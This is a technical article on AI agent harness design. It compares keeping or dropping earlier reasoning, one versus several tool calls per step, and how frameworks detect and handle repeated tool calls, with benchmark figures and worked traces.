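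| Web search, several agents | *AgentWebBench* | 33.4 | 12.3 |

Reasoning helped in most of these tasks, sometimes a lot. But in the deep-research tasks of *AgentWebBench*, the model already did well without it, and one setup without reasoning got the highest scores for clarity and insight. DeepSeek found little difference on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The model solved 73.1% of the tasks in the main test and 72% to 74% in other setups, including one without reasoning.

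Turning reasoning off removes the initial plan as well as the thoughts between calls, so these results don't isolate the benefit of interleaving. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a narrower test on visual puzzles, in which researchers removed only a tool that one agent used to write private notes. The share of puzzles solved within two attempts fell from 57.50% to 51.75%, and the cost fell by 32%. The researchers could not tell whether the notes helped because of their structure or because they gave the model more text to work in.

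More reasoning can also be useless or harmful. *ToolSearcher* (2026) tested three general-purpose models on choosing tools from a large collection, and turning on their reasoning did not improve their choices overall. The researchers suggest that extra reasoning may lead a search away from the function the task needs. DeepSeek found that its model often rechecked its work needlessly, causing some runs to exceed the context window.

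### Keeping or discarding earlier thoughts

A model that reasons at every step doesn't necessarily see its earlier reasoning. The harness, or the provider's software, may delete old thoughts before the next call to save space. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report from the Chinese company MiniMax, writes the difference as two ways to update the transcript $H_t$ after a thought $r_t$, an action $a_t$ and an observation $o_t$:

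$$H_{t+1} = H_t \oplus (r_t, a_t) \oplus o_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad H_{t+1}^{\text{drop}} = H_t \oplus a_t \oplus o_t$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means appending. Under the second rule, the model can still write out reasoning before each action, but it has to work out its plan and partial conclusions again from the calls and results.

MiniMax (2025) measured the effect on its M2 model, which it had trained to build on earlier thoughts.

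| Benchmark | Type of task | Thoughts kept | Thoughts discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² | Customer service with tools | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA | General assistant questions | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | Practical agent tasks | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 69.4 | 67.2 |

Keeping M2's earlier thoughts in the record improved its scores on all five benchmarks, by between 2.2 and 23 points. MiniMax gave no margins of error, so the smallest gain could be chance. The test may also overstate how much information the old thoughts contain, because M2 was trained with a full record and isn't used to working with part of it deleted.

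Many developers were unintentionally discarding this reasoning. MiniMax traced the problem to OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface, which had no way to send reasoning back with the next request. DeepSeek's software keeps reasoning while only tool results arrive and deletes it when the user sends a new message. Some harnesses return tool results as user messages, which triggers the deletion at every step. DeepSeek recommends turning reasoning off in those harnesses.

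*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) later reported a different result, after deleting all past thoughts from runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash while keeping every call and observation. On 80 tasks, the average score rose from 62.7 to 71.8 and token use fell by 63%. Most of the gain came from security tasks, while coding scores hardly changed. Deleting a random 5% of the reasoning also raised the average by 5.3 points. Such a small random deletion has no obvious reason to help, so an unusually weak baseline run may explain part of both gains.

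In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues fixed the state of the task and changed only which thoughts were available to the model. The score was 0.872 with either all thoughts or only the latest one, but fell to 0.760 without the latest and to 0.675 with none. Once the agent had written the relevant code to a file, however, deleting the reasoning made no difference. They conclude that a thought matters most while it is the only record of a plan or conclusion.

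This could explain why MiniMax found a small effect in bug fixing, where much of the progress is saved in the code. In customer service or web search, a conclusion such as "this customer doesn't qualify for a refund" may exist only in a thought. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* complicates this explanation because it lists software engineering among the tasks with especially large gains, though it gives no figures.

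Outside tool use, keeping earlier reasoning can make results worse. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested this with Qwen3.8-Flash in conversations with a goal, such as persuading someone to donate. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning lowered average results on three of the four tasks and raised them on the fourth.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a harness that has to shorten a long transcript should delete old thoughts only after their conclusions appear in a call, a file or an observation. Deleting observations can lead to repeated errors. When Wang and colleagues hid an error message that the agent had already received, the agent ran another command and got the same error.

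## What is gained and lost by allowing one tool call per step?

In the original ReAct loop, each model reply contains at most one tool call. Most current models can also put several calls in one reply, and the harness can run them at the same time and return the results together. A developer can prevent this parallel tool calling with a provider's setting or a check at point A. With one call per reply, the model sees each result before choosing the next call, but it has to reply more often and reread its transcript each time.

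### What the limit gains

With one call per step, the model writes each call after reading the previous result, as it did in the question about Ilse Marend. Calls in the same reply can't use each other's results. *SAP* (2026), a method for generating training conversations with tool calls, puts dependent calls in separate groups for this reason. The results within a group become visible only when all its calls have finished.

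The limit also lets the model and the harness check the effect of each call before the next one runs. For example, an agent may have to move a meeting and then email the participants. If the calendar rejects the new time, an agent that makes one call per step can read the rejection before it sends the email, whereas an agent that put both calls in one reply may already have told the participants the wrong time.

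Allowing one call per step also makes errors easier to locate, because each thought explains one call and each observation comes from one call. If five calls run together and a record ends up wrong, the developer has to work out which call changed it and in what order the calls ran. Rules about repeated calls are simpler too, because the agent has the result of one call before it makes the next, whereas two identical calls in the same reply have no earlier result to compare.

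These advantages follow from how the loop works. The experiments below measured accuracy, tokens and time, but not how much easier it is to find a fault.

### The cost of re-reading the transcript

An agent that makes twelve tool calls one at a time needs twelve model replies before the answer, and each reply usually includes its own thought. The agent also waits longer, because tools that could have run together run one after another.

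Re-reading can cost even more, because the model reads the first result again at every later step. Suppose the prompt has $P$ tokens, the run needs $n$ calls, each call adds $c$ tokens to the transcript, and the model makes $m$ calls per step. The run then has $n/m$ steps with calls. At step $k$, the model reads the prompt and everything from the $k-1$ earlier steps, which is $P + (k-1)mc$ tokens. The sum over all these steps is

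$$\sum_{k=1}^{n/m}\bigl[P + (k-1)mc\bigr] = \frac{n}{m}P + \frac{cn}{2}\left(\frac{n}{m} - 1\right)$$

This is the input the model reads before the last results return. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens and 12 calls that add 1,000 tokens each, the formula gives:

| Calls per step | Steps | Prompt tokens read | Tokens from earlier calls read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 24,000 | 66,000 | 90,000 |
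| 2 | 6 | 12,000 | 30,000 | 42,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 26,000 |
| 12 | 1 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

To write the answer, the model then reads the full 14,000 tokens once more in every case.

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, so the limit of one call per step adds many more tokens in long runs. With 48 calls, the totals are about 1.22 million tokens at one call per step and 392,000 at three, a gap 13 times as large as with 12 calls.

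*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent formula and compares it with recorded runs. Among runs of the same task, those with 10% more steps used about 14% to 16% more input.

Caching lowers the price of all this re-reading. A provider can store the part of the transcript it has already processed and charge less when the harness sends it again. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, put the price of cached input at 5% to 10% of the price of new input. For GPT-6.1-Sol, they paid $2.20 per million tokens for ordinary input, $2.75 for input that the provider stored, and $0.11 for each later reading of it. At those prices, including the final reading, the input for the 12-call example costs:

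| Calls per step | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.9 cents | 4.8 cents |
| 3 | 8.8 cents | 4.1 cents |

Caching nearly closes the gap in a run this short, but it helps less in long ones. Park and colleagues found that cached reads made up 13% to 30% of the cost of model calls when transcripts were short and 53% to 73% when they were longest. Once a transcript holds 100,000 tokens, a simple text search can cost as much as 10,000 tokens of new input, even if it returns almost nothing. Transcripts this long are normal in practice. In two public collections of coding-agent runs, transcripts averaged 99,000 and 140,000 tokens, with more than 80 steps per run.

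### A direct test on web research

*W&D* (Lin, Liew and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of tool calls per step in a research agent. The main tests used GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort on the first 100 tasks of BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark. The agent had a search tool and a tool that used a second model to extract information from a page.

Before every reply, the harness inserted a message telling the model to make $m$ or $m+1$ tool calls if it needed any. Lin and colleagues found this more reliable than a single instruction at the start. When a run reached its step limit, the harness inserted another message telling the model to answer without calling tools.

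With a limit of 100 steps, one call per step gave 66% accuracy, and the 100 tasks cost $102.5. Runs averaged 45.7 steps and 1,523 seconds. With three calls per step, accuracy was 68% and the cost was $65.7, and runs averaged 23.8 steps and 904 seconds.

The next table gives percent accuracy for each step limit and number of calls per step, with the average number of steps in brackets. Without tools, the model scored 8%.

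| Step limit | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 5 calls | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 (9.7) | 45 (9.6) | 48 (9.2) | 53 (9.1) | 56 (10.0) |
| 25 | 55 (20.3) | 62 (17.4) | 68 (16.0) | 65 (15.6) | 67 (13.4) |
| 50 | 60 (31.9) | 63 (26.5) | 66 (21.0) | 64 (18.4) | 65 (15.7) |
| 100 | 66 (45.7) | 68 (27.1) | 68 (23.8) | 60 (19.9) | 63 (15.2) |
| 150 | 70 (49.8) | 66 (26.2) | 73 (21.0) | – | – |
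| 300 | 67 (54.7) | – | – | – | – |

A sample of 100 tasks is too small to establish a two-point difference. The margin of error on a score near 67% is about ±9 points, and the one-call agent's score dropped from 70% to 67% when its limit rose from 150 steps to 300. Three calls per step made this agent cheaper and faster with no visible loss of accuracy, and these savings were proportionally much larger than the two-point difference.

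Extra calls per step seemed to help accuracy most when the agent had few steps. With 10 steps, accuracy rose with every increase in calls per step, from 44% to 56%. With 100 steps, it did not rise consistently, and the agents making five or eight calls per step scored below the agent making one.

However, each row compares agents that did different amounts of searching. The one-call agent scored 66% with about 45 calls per run under the 100-step limit, the three-call agent scored 68% with about the same number under the 25-step limit, and the five-call agent scored only 53% with about 40 under the 10-step limit. These counts assume that every step but the last contained the required number of calls. Grouping calls in threes apparently wasted little, but fitting a similar number into nine steps did worse. Part of the lower score may come from the 10-step limit, which cuts off hard tasks that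 could have run much longer.

Lin and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why parallel calls might improve accuracy, and they offer three explanations:

- **Better sources.** Asked what share of parliamentary seats women held in Northern Africa in 2021, the one-call agent took 22.25% from a database. The parallel agent searched several places and chose the figure of 24.3% from the United Nations Statistical Yearbook, which was correct.
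- **Checking by redundancy.** In a question about tuition at Virginia Tech, the page tool failed to read a PDF and its second model invented an answer. The one-call agent accepted it. The parallel agent had made several similar requests, got inconsistent inventions back, and searched again.
- **Simpler queries.** For a question about a football match, the one-call agent put the referee's nationality, the yellow cards, the substitutions and the years into a single search. The parallel agent searched separately for the referees of the 1990 and 1994 World Cups and got better results.

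These are individual cases, so they don't show how often each explanation applies. An agent limited to one call per step could have made the extra searches in later steps. The instruction to search more may therefore explain some of the benefit that Lin and colleagues attribute to parallel calls.

Lin and colleagues also tried changing the number of calls during a run, with a limit of 100 steps. A descending schedule, with three calls per step for the first 25 steps, two for the next 25 and one after that, scored 74%. The reverse order scored 63%. Letting the model choose between one and four calls, with advice to make more of them early on, scored 72%. They conclude that an agent should explore broadly first and then narrow its search. But the average run on the descending schedule lasted only 23.5 steps, so many runs probably ended before the number of calls fell. For those runs, the schedule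 was identical to a constant three calls, which scored 68%, and the six-point difference could easily be chance.

Open models gained little from making three tool calls per step instead of one. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 38% to 39% and Qwen3-235B from 8% to 11%. DeepSeek's runs became shorter, but Qwen's grew from 18.5 steps to 52.1, so parallel calls don't always shorten a run.

On the full BrowseComp benchmark, the parallel agent scored 62.2% with GPT-5 at medium effort. OpenAI had reported 54.9% at high effort, but it used a different harness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of parallel calls.

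### How many calls models make by choice

Lin and colleagues told the model how many calls to make, whereas the 11 models tested in *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) chose for themselves. The benchmark has 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music app and a meeting app, and an agent succeeds only if it leaves the database in exactly the right state.

Grok 4.5 averaged 2.06 calls per step and Seed 2.1 Pro averaged 1.80. These two models used an average of 1.18 million tokens per task, compared with 0.44 million for the models that made at least four calls per step. On a shared subset of 265 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 60.4 calls in 12.5 steps, while Grok 4.5 averaged 59.0 calls in 30.4 steps, so Grok reread its transcript far more often to make about the same number of calls.

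The models differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a test that changes only the number of calls. Models that made more calls per step were not necessarily more successful. On the same subset, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged nearly five calls per step and had the lowest success rate, while Grok 4.5 came fourth. Grok used many tokens, but they were cheaper, so it cost $0.50 per task on the full benchmark, compared with $1.79 for GPT-5.5.

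How often a model makes parallel calls also varies between benchmarks. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs run faster, 57.1% of Grok 4.6's tool-using steps contained more than one call, compared with 1.6% of Hy3's. In *E-Bench*, by contrast, Hy3 made about five calls per step, more than twice as many as Grok 4.5. The two benchmarks tested different versions of Grok, and *Accelerate Bench* ran Grok in a different harness from the other models. The task and the harness probably affect how often parallel calls occur as much as the model does.

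In *RecToolBench* (2026), a benchmark for recommendation tasks, some small models mostly made one call per round on harder tasks until they hit the limit, even when the calls were independent.

Asking for parallel calls in the prompt can raise the total cost. Park and colleagues added such an instruction for GPT-6-Luna, a small and cheap model, on 100 coding tasks. The average number of steps fell from 32 to 26, but the number of calls rose from 37.6 to 41.6, and the total cost rose by 2%. Luna sometimes made needless calls just to group them, despite an instruction not to. The formula above assumes that the agent needs the same calls either way, but here it made more.

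### Which calls can share a step

Two calls can safely share a step if neither needs the other's result and neither changes something the other reads or writes.

Suppose the question is which of two invented composers, Ilse Marend and Tor Aldine, was born first. Both names are in the question, so the model can write `search[Ilse Marend]` and `search[Tor Aldine]` in one reply. Neither search changes Wikipedia, and their order doesn't affect the results. With the token figures above, the model reads 2,000 tokens before the last result instead of 5,000.

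Even here, combining calls can go wrong with the original ReAct tools, because `lookup` searches the page the agent opened last. A `lookup[born]` in the same reply could search either composer's page, depending on the order in which the calls run.

**Batching is unsafe** for the question about the railway station in Marend's birthplace. The model doesn't know the town before the first search, so it would have to guess the town to include the second search in the same step. If it guesses Norrhavn, the harness runs `search[Ilse Marend]` and `search[Norrhavn]`, both valid calls, and the second observation may name the architect of Norrhavn's station. A careful model would see from the first observation that Marend was born in Halvorsted and would have wasted only one call, but a less careful model might submit the wrong architect.

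A wrong guess can do lasting damage when a tool changes things. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) had each tool declare whether it only computes, reads, writes, or does something irreversible, such as sending an email or making a payment. It also declares which records it reads and writes. The harness can then work out which calls may run together and which must wait. An irreversible call can run only in a later turn, after the user has confirmed it.

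Their harness also lets a call refer to the result of an earlier call in the same reply. For example, the model might write a reference to the ID of the first event found, and the harness fills it in once the first call has run. This lets the model make some dependent calls without guessing. It would work for the station question only if the first tool returned the birthplace as a separate field, because a reference can copy a value but can't find a town's name in a paragraph.

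Kovalenko and Redchych trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on tasks in two styles, with several tool calls per turn and with one, and tested it on 498 office tasks. It solved 99.4% of them with several calls per turn and all of them with one. Allowing several calls reduced the number of turns with actions by 41% and prompt tokens by 23%. The test tasks were of the same kinds as the training tasks, but success was also about equal on shopping tools that were not in its training, at 79.0% and 77.9%.

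Not every toolset comes with such declarations. For *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models label pairs of tools as strongly dependent, conditionally related or independent. About two thirds of the 50,011 tools in their library depended on another tool or had one depending on them. They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write out the dependencies before making its calls. It had the best average success rate of the systems they tested, some of which used the much larger GPT-4.1. They also trained it to search for suitable tools, so its success can't be attributed to planning the dependencies alone.

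One compromise is to run reads together but allow only one write per step. Zhou and colleagues tested something close to this in a study of automatically improved instructions for agents. On a benchmark of business workflows, 56% of the writes by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash shared a step with another write under the original instructions. Under the revised instructions, almost none did, while reads stayed grouped. This keeps two writes in the same step from overwriting each other. But success was 41.7% to 44.7% under the revised instructions, compared with 45.0% under the original ones. The model also processed about 18% more input, and spreading calls over more steps accounted for roughly half of the increase. Other instructions changed too, so this isn't a clean test of the rule, but the results give no sign that it improved success.

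Allowing only one write per step also doesn't prevent a write that is wrong in itself. In a failed run that Zheng and colleagues describe, Hy3 set a favourite-friend marker in the wrong direction. It later checked the record and wrote the correct marker, but left the wrong one in place.

### Tool calls written as code

A harness can keep the limit of one call per step and still run dozens of tools if the model writes that call as a short script. Each tool is a function in the script, and the harness runs the script and returns what it prints. For example, to add every unavailable song in a list to a playlist, the model writes a loop instead of one call per song.

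Zheng and colleagues tested this by giving the same 11 models a tool for running Python. On average, the models made 15.9 direct calls per task, down from 60.4, and took 9.9 steps, down from 14.9. Every model became more accurate and cheaper to run. Opus 4.8 rose from 68.8% to 81.1% while its cost per task fell from $3.40 to $0.83. Code can also filter and count, and tasks that needed those abilities gained the most, so the higher accuracy can't be attributed to grouping calls alone.

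*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared scripts with ordinary JSON calls in 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 309 tasks from a standard function-calling benchmark, scripts did at least as well as JSON calls in 11 models. The other three, all older or smaller OpenAI models, often wrote the characters `\n` where the script needed a real line break, so any script longer than a line failed.

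Scripts had a clear advantage when a task needed many independent calls. Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call in JSON up to 70 calls per reply, but it began to leave some out at 72 and never made all of them at 100. With a script, it made all 100. GPT-5.6-Sol managed 100 in either format, so this isn't a general limit of JSON. Scripts used more tokens than JSON for small sets of calls, because the instructions for writing scripts are long, but they used fewer from about 26 calls upward.

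Calls that depend on another call's result are riskier. One task asked for the circumference of a circle with a radius of 7, and then for the perimeter of a square with that circumference as its side. The model's script called the circumference tool but ignored the result. Instead, the model calculated $2\pi \times 7 \approx 43.98$ itself and passed that number to the second tool. The value was right because the model knew the formula. If the first tool had looked up a composer's birthplace, ignoring its result would have meant passing a guess to the second tool.

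The test made this behaviour almost unavoidable because its tools were stand-ins that returned their own arguments, so the first call never produced a circumference for the script to use. With working tools, a script can store one result and pass it to the next call. The harness in *Policy as Code* (2026) supports this by running dependent calls one after another in ordinary Python, and it also has a `batch` function that runs independent reads together.

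Still, the model can't read anything while a script is running. A script can copy a field or follow a condition the model wrote in advance, but it can't react to an unexpected sentence on a page. If the next call depends on interpreting text, the script has to stop and return the text to the model, so the agent is back to working one step at a time.

Code also makes "one call per step" ambiguous. Hugging Face defines a smolagents step as containing one tool call, but the library's default agent writes Python, so a single action can contain many calls. The library also has a setting for the number of threads that run parallel tool calls in its JSON-based agent. A developer who needs a limit of one call per step has to enforce it in the harness.

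## What counts as a repeated call, and what rules do frameworks apply?

When an agent calls the same tool again with the same arguments, it already has a result for that call, so the repeat can waste a step. But a repeat can also be useful, as the second `lookup[railway]` was in the question about Ilse Marend. A rule against repetition has to separate useful repeats from wasteful ones, and developers use different criteria to do this.

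### Four kinds of repetition

The clearest waste is a repeated call that returns the same observation. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming puzzles into tasks with tools. An agent running the small model Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server from row 3, column 0, and the tool returned the server at that position. After some other work, the agent repeated the search twice and got the same coordinates both times, because it had not yet marked the server as visited.

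Even a repeat of this kind can be sensible. If a web page fails to load because its server is overloaded, the agent can't know in advance that the second attempt will return the same error.

The same call can also return a new observation. An agent may check a long-running job every minute (polling) or rerun the same tests after editing the code. The CodeGym search would have been useful too if the agent had marked the server first.

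A reworded call has different arguments but the same purpose, as when an agent searches for "Marend birthplace" and then "where was Marend born". The new wording may find a better page or the same ones. An agent can also alternate between two calls, opening one page, then another, then the first again. Each call differs from the one before it, so a rule that compares only consecutive calls can't detect the pattern.

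Chen and colleagues counted similar categories of repetition in Qwen3-8B's runs on 300 CodeGym tasks, where the model had access to the full transcript. An odds ratio above 1 means runs with that kind of repetition failed more often than runs without it.

| Kind of repetition | Runs with at least one | Share of all calls | Odds ratio of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same call, same observation | 28.6% | 6.6% | 1.62 |
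| Same call, new observation | 30.0% | 8.9% | 2.00 |
| Same tool, different arguments, with only a small change or the same observation | 75.7% | 46.7% | 0.68 |
| Same tool, arguments alternating A–B–A | 3.3% | 0.4% | 3.10 |

More than half of the identical calls returned something new, so a harness that refused every identical call would have blocked more of these than unproductive ones. When the harness summarized old parts of the transcript, unproductive repeats rose to 24.8% of calls, while repeats that returned something new made up 10.7%.

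Near-identical calls were more common in runs that succeeded, so a rule that treated them as loops would mostly flag ordinary work. This finding may not apply to reworded web searches, because changing one digit in a CodeGym call may simply move the search to the next cell of a grid.

The odds ratios don't show that repetition causes failure. Hard tasks probably lead to both more repeated calls and more failures, which would explain why even repeats that returned new results were associated with failure. The figure for alternation is based on only about 30 runs.

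### A formal test and a worked trace

Chen and colleagues define an unproductive repeat precisely. Let $a_t$ be the tool call at step $t$ and $o_t$ its observation. A function $\kappa$ puts the call in a standard form, so that differences in spacing or the order of arguments don't count. The pair $x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$ identifies the step, and the test asks whether the same pair has occurred before:

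$$s_t = \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,x_t \in \{x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}\}\,\bigr]$$

The value $s_t$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The observations must match character for character. A run counts as looping if $s_t = 1$ at any step, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop.

In the invented trace below, an agent is fixing a program that forgets to apply a discount.

| $t$ | Tool call | Observation | Same call earlier? | $s_t$ |
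|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `run_tests(dir="tests")` | 1 failed: discount missing | No | 0 |
| 2 | `read_file(path="rates.py", lines="1-20")` | DISCOUNT = 0.1 | No | 0 |
| 3 | `edit_file(path="cart.py", change="apply discount")` | Saved. | No | 0 |
| 4 | `run_tests(dir="tests")` | 1 failed: discount applied twice | Step 1 | 0 |
| 5 | `read_file(lines="1-20", path="rates.py")` | DISCOUNT = 0.1 | Step 2 | 1 |
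| 6 | `edit_file(path="cart.py", change="remove second discount")` | Saved. | No | 0 |

Step 4 repeats a call but returns a new result, which shows that the agent's edit introduced another bug. Step 5 is the useless repeat. Its arguments are in a different order from those in step 2, but $\kappa$ gives both calls the same form, and the file hasn't changed. Step 6 returns the same word as step 3, but the call is different, so the pair is new.

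At point B, before the calls run, steps 4 and 5 look equally suspicious, so the test belongs at point C.

How strictly the harness compares observations seems to matter more than how it compares calls. Chen and colleagues collected training examples from unproductive repeats that the agent later escaped, and the standard test yielded 9,403. On the same runs, comparing calls as exact strings, without $\kappa$, yielded 9,294, while treating observations as matching if they were at least 90% similar yielded 10,265.

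Exact comparison fails when an observation contains something that changes every time. If a test report ends with "finished in 0.42 seconds", two runs with the same failures will rarely match. A looser comparison may treat two results as equal when they differ by a single important digit.

### Rules that frameworks use

The smolagents library's default prompt instructs the model never to repeat an earlier tool call "with the exact same parameters". Taken literally, this rule forbids step 4 of the trace as well as step 5, all polling, and every retry after a temporary fault, but it allows any reworded call.

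The settings that Hugging Face documents for smolagents don't enforce the rule. They include a default limit of 20 steps but no built-in check for duplicate calls. Developers can also replace the prompt template, which removes the rule unless they copy it into the new one.

OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, instead uses code to check for five patterns. The detector is on by default and can halt the run.

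| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The same action with the same observation | 4 times |
| The same action, ending in an error each time | 3 times |
| Messages from the agent in a row, without progress | 3 messages |
| Two action–observation pairs in alternation | 6 cycles |
| Repeated errors from a full context window | No number given |

A threshold of four leaves room for a retry or two, but the rule can still be wrong. In the documentation's demonstration, the user tells the agent to run the same file-listing command five times, and the detector flags the agent after the fourth, even though the agent is only following instructions. The detector would also flag an agent that checks on a slow job and gets "still running" four times in a row.

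How a detector compares steps determines which loops it misses. OpenHands compares actions by their tool, content and accompanying thought, so a model that repeats a command but words its thought differently each time would apparently go undetected. A 2025 version of the source code checked only the last four steps for identical pairs, so it would have missed the CodeGym agent, which never made more than two identical searches in a row. That version tested for alternation over the last six steps, which is three cycles, while the documentation gives six cycles. It also compared the results of shell commands by exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and ignored the output, so four checks of a growing log file would have counted as a loop. The current documentation lists the content of the observation as the basis for comparison instead.

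OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many providers' models, offers a more adjustable detector. According to OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection*, the detector is off by default and counts a separate streak of identical calls for each tool. Calling other tools in between doesn't reset the streak, but changing the tool's inputs does. Five identical calls in one reply count as one, because the model wrote them all before receiving a result.

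The harness responds more strongly as the streak gets longer. At the recommended settings, it only records a streak of 2. At 3, it refuses the call and tells the model why, and at 6 it ends the run. Developers can add two milder responses: a message telling the model that it is repeating itself, and a single turn on a stronger model. OpenRouter warns that if a harness refuses calls but never ends the run, the model may keep retrying the refused call until it reaches some other limit.

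Developers can also use a setting named `loopKey` to define what counts as the same call. A search tool can ignore capital letters and surrounding spaces, so that "Cats" and " cats " match. A shell tool can compare only the command and the folder it runs in. Developers can turn counting off for a tool that checks the status of a job.

Without such a setting, OpenRouter's rule can interfere with normal programming. If an agent repeatedly edits a file and reruns the tests, the test tool's streak grows, because edits made with another tool don't reset it and the detector doesn't compare results. After a few rounds, the harness would block the tests even if each run had shown progress. The detector would also miss an agent that alternates between two inputs to the same tool, since each change resets the streak.

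OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has moved from a complicated rule to a simple one. In July 2026, the detector in OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* kept the last 30 calls and had separate tests for repeats, polling and alternation. It compared results after removing details such as a command's duration and process number. It warned at 10 repeats and blocked at 20. It was off by default because OpenClaw considered it useful mainly for smaller models.

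By late November, OpenClaw had dropped those tests. The guard now described in OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* is on by default. It compares each call only with the one before it and ignores results. The third identical call in a row still runs, but the harness attaches a note telling the model to change its approach. At the twentieth, the harness ends the turn without running the call. Tools that poll or wait can be declared repeatable, and the guard skips them. If a model keeps calling a tool that doesn't exist, the guard counts the calls by name alone, so changing the arguments doesn't reset the count.

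Other coding agents leave the decision to the user or the model. In version 1 of the coding agent OpenCode, three calls with identical input trigger a request for the user's approval, according to OpenCode's *Permissions*. But an automatic mode approves all such requests, so the check has no effect in unattended runs. Version 2 no longer includes this permission, as OpenCode notes. According to the code of version 0.3.2 of Koda, another coding agent, Claude Code and Codex had no loop detection and trusted the model. Koda follows Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, in sending the model a message first and stopping only if it detects a second loop.

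The main rules compare as follows.

| Rule | What counts as the same | What it misses | What it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | Any earlier call with the same parameters | Reworded calls, and any repeat the model makes despite the rule | Tests after an edit, polling, retries |
| OpenHands | Recent steps with the same action and observation | Loops with other work in between, reworded thoughts | A slow job whose status hasn't changed |
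| OpenRouter | The same inputs to one tool, even with other tools in between | One tool alternating between two inputs | Tests rerun after each edit |
| OpenClaw | The same call as the one just before | Alternation and any other loop with a different call in between | Polling with a tool not declared repeatable |

On the six-step trace, only the smolagents rule forbids the useless step 5, but it also forbids the useful step 4. OpenHands and OpenClaw would do nothing, and OpenRouter would at most record the two repeats. These detectors can stop a run that is badly stuck, but they allow occasional wasted calls.

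Reworded calls are the hardest to catch because the harness needs a way to tell whether two differently worded calls have the same purpose. The coding agent VT Code handles some simple cases. Its code in *vtcode-core 0.98.2* treats different ways of writing the same folder path as equal and limits similar reads of one target to five. For web searches, a developer would need a rule for which queries mean the same thing, or a second model to compare them.

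### When a stored result can replace a call

When a call is repeated, a harness can return the stored result of the first call instead of refusing. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends this for frequently used tool results and lists repeated identical calls within a session as a common waste of money.

A stored result is safe to reuse if running the tool again would return the same thing. This is true of a calculator and of a search over a fixed collection of documents. In the trace, the harness could safely return the stored result at step 5, because nothing had changed `rates.py` since step 2.

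At step 4, a stored result would wrongly show the discount as still missing, and the agent might add it again, although its first edit had already applied it twice. In the CodeGym task, the agent would keep getting the same server from a stored result, even after marking it as visited, and could never move on. Reusing the first result of `lookup[railway]` would have kept the agent from seeing the sentence with the architect's name.

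A harness can reduce these errors by discarding a stored result when something it depends on changes. Kovalenko and Redchych's tools would make this possible because each one declares the records it reads and writes. After an edit to `cart.py`, the harness would discard the stored test result but keep the stored contents of `rates.py`. A general shell tool is harder because one command can change almost anything. Prices and news change without any action by the agent, so their stored results need a time limit. The harness also shouldn't store a temporary error, or every retry will return that error.

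AWS lists relying only on exact matching as another mistake, because agents phrase the same request in different ways. It recommends storage that matches requests by meaning. This saves more calls, but it can confuse similar requests that need different answers, such as searches for the referees at the 1990 and 1994 World Cups, which differ by a single digit.

### Repeated calls that change something

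If the call makes a payment or sends an email, the second call alone can cause harm. A threshold of 3 or 20 is too late, and so is any test at point C, because the payment or email has already gone out when the observation arrives.

The formal test may miss a repeated call. For example, two identical payments usually return different receipt numbers, so the second observation is new and $s_t = 0$. OpenClaw's July detector handled this for messages by removing message IDs and timestamps from the results before comparing them.

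A sensible retry can also be dangerous. If a payment request times out, trying again might complete the payment or charge the customer twice. Akka's *How do you retry an agent step without repeating its side effect?* points out that a lost response looks the same whether or not the payment went through. Akka, which sells software for running agents reliably, recommends that the program running the agent record whether each call was executed. On a retry, the program checks the record, skips a completed call and reuses its result.

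Reusing a stored result is therefore safe for payments but wrong for tests run after an edit. The record can still miss a payment if the connection fails after the provider has taken the money but before the harness learns of it. Many payment services therefore accept a unique key with each request and ignore a second request with the same key. Without such a key, the harness can check the account's recent payments before retrying.

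The key has to identify the intended payment, not just its arguments. A user may want to send the same friend €20 twice, and a harness that matched only the amount and recipient would silently drop the second payment. If the model requests an identical payment at a later step, the call doesn't show whether this is a new payment or a mistake, so the harness can pause at point B and ask the user.

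## Why do models repeat calls that have already failed?

Agents often repeat a failed tool call, even though the failure usually returns an error message that gives the model a reason to try something else. Yao and colleagues saw this with the first ReAct agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a study of how to test agents for risks such as fraud and data leaks, counted how often agents made an identical call at least three times in a row. One model did this in 12.4% of its samples and another in 28.9%.

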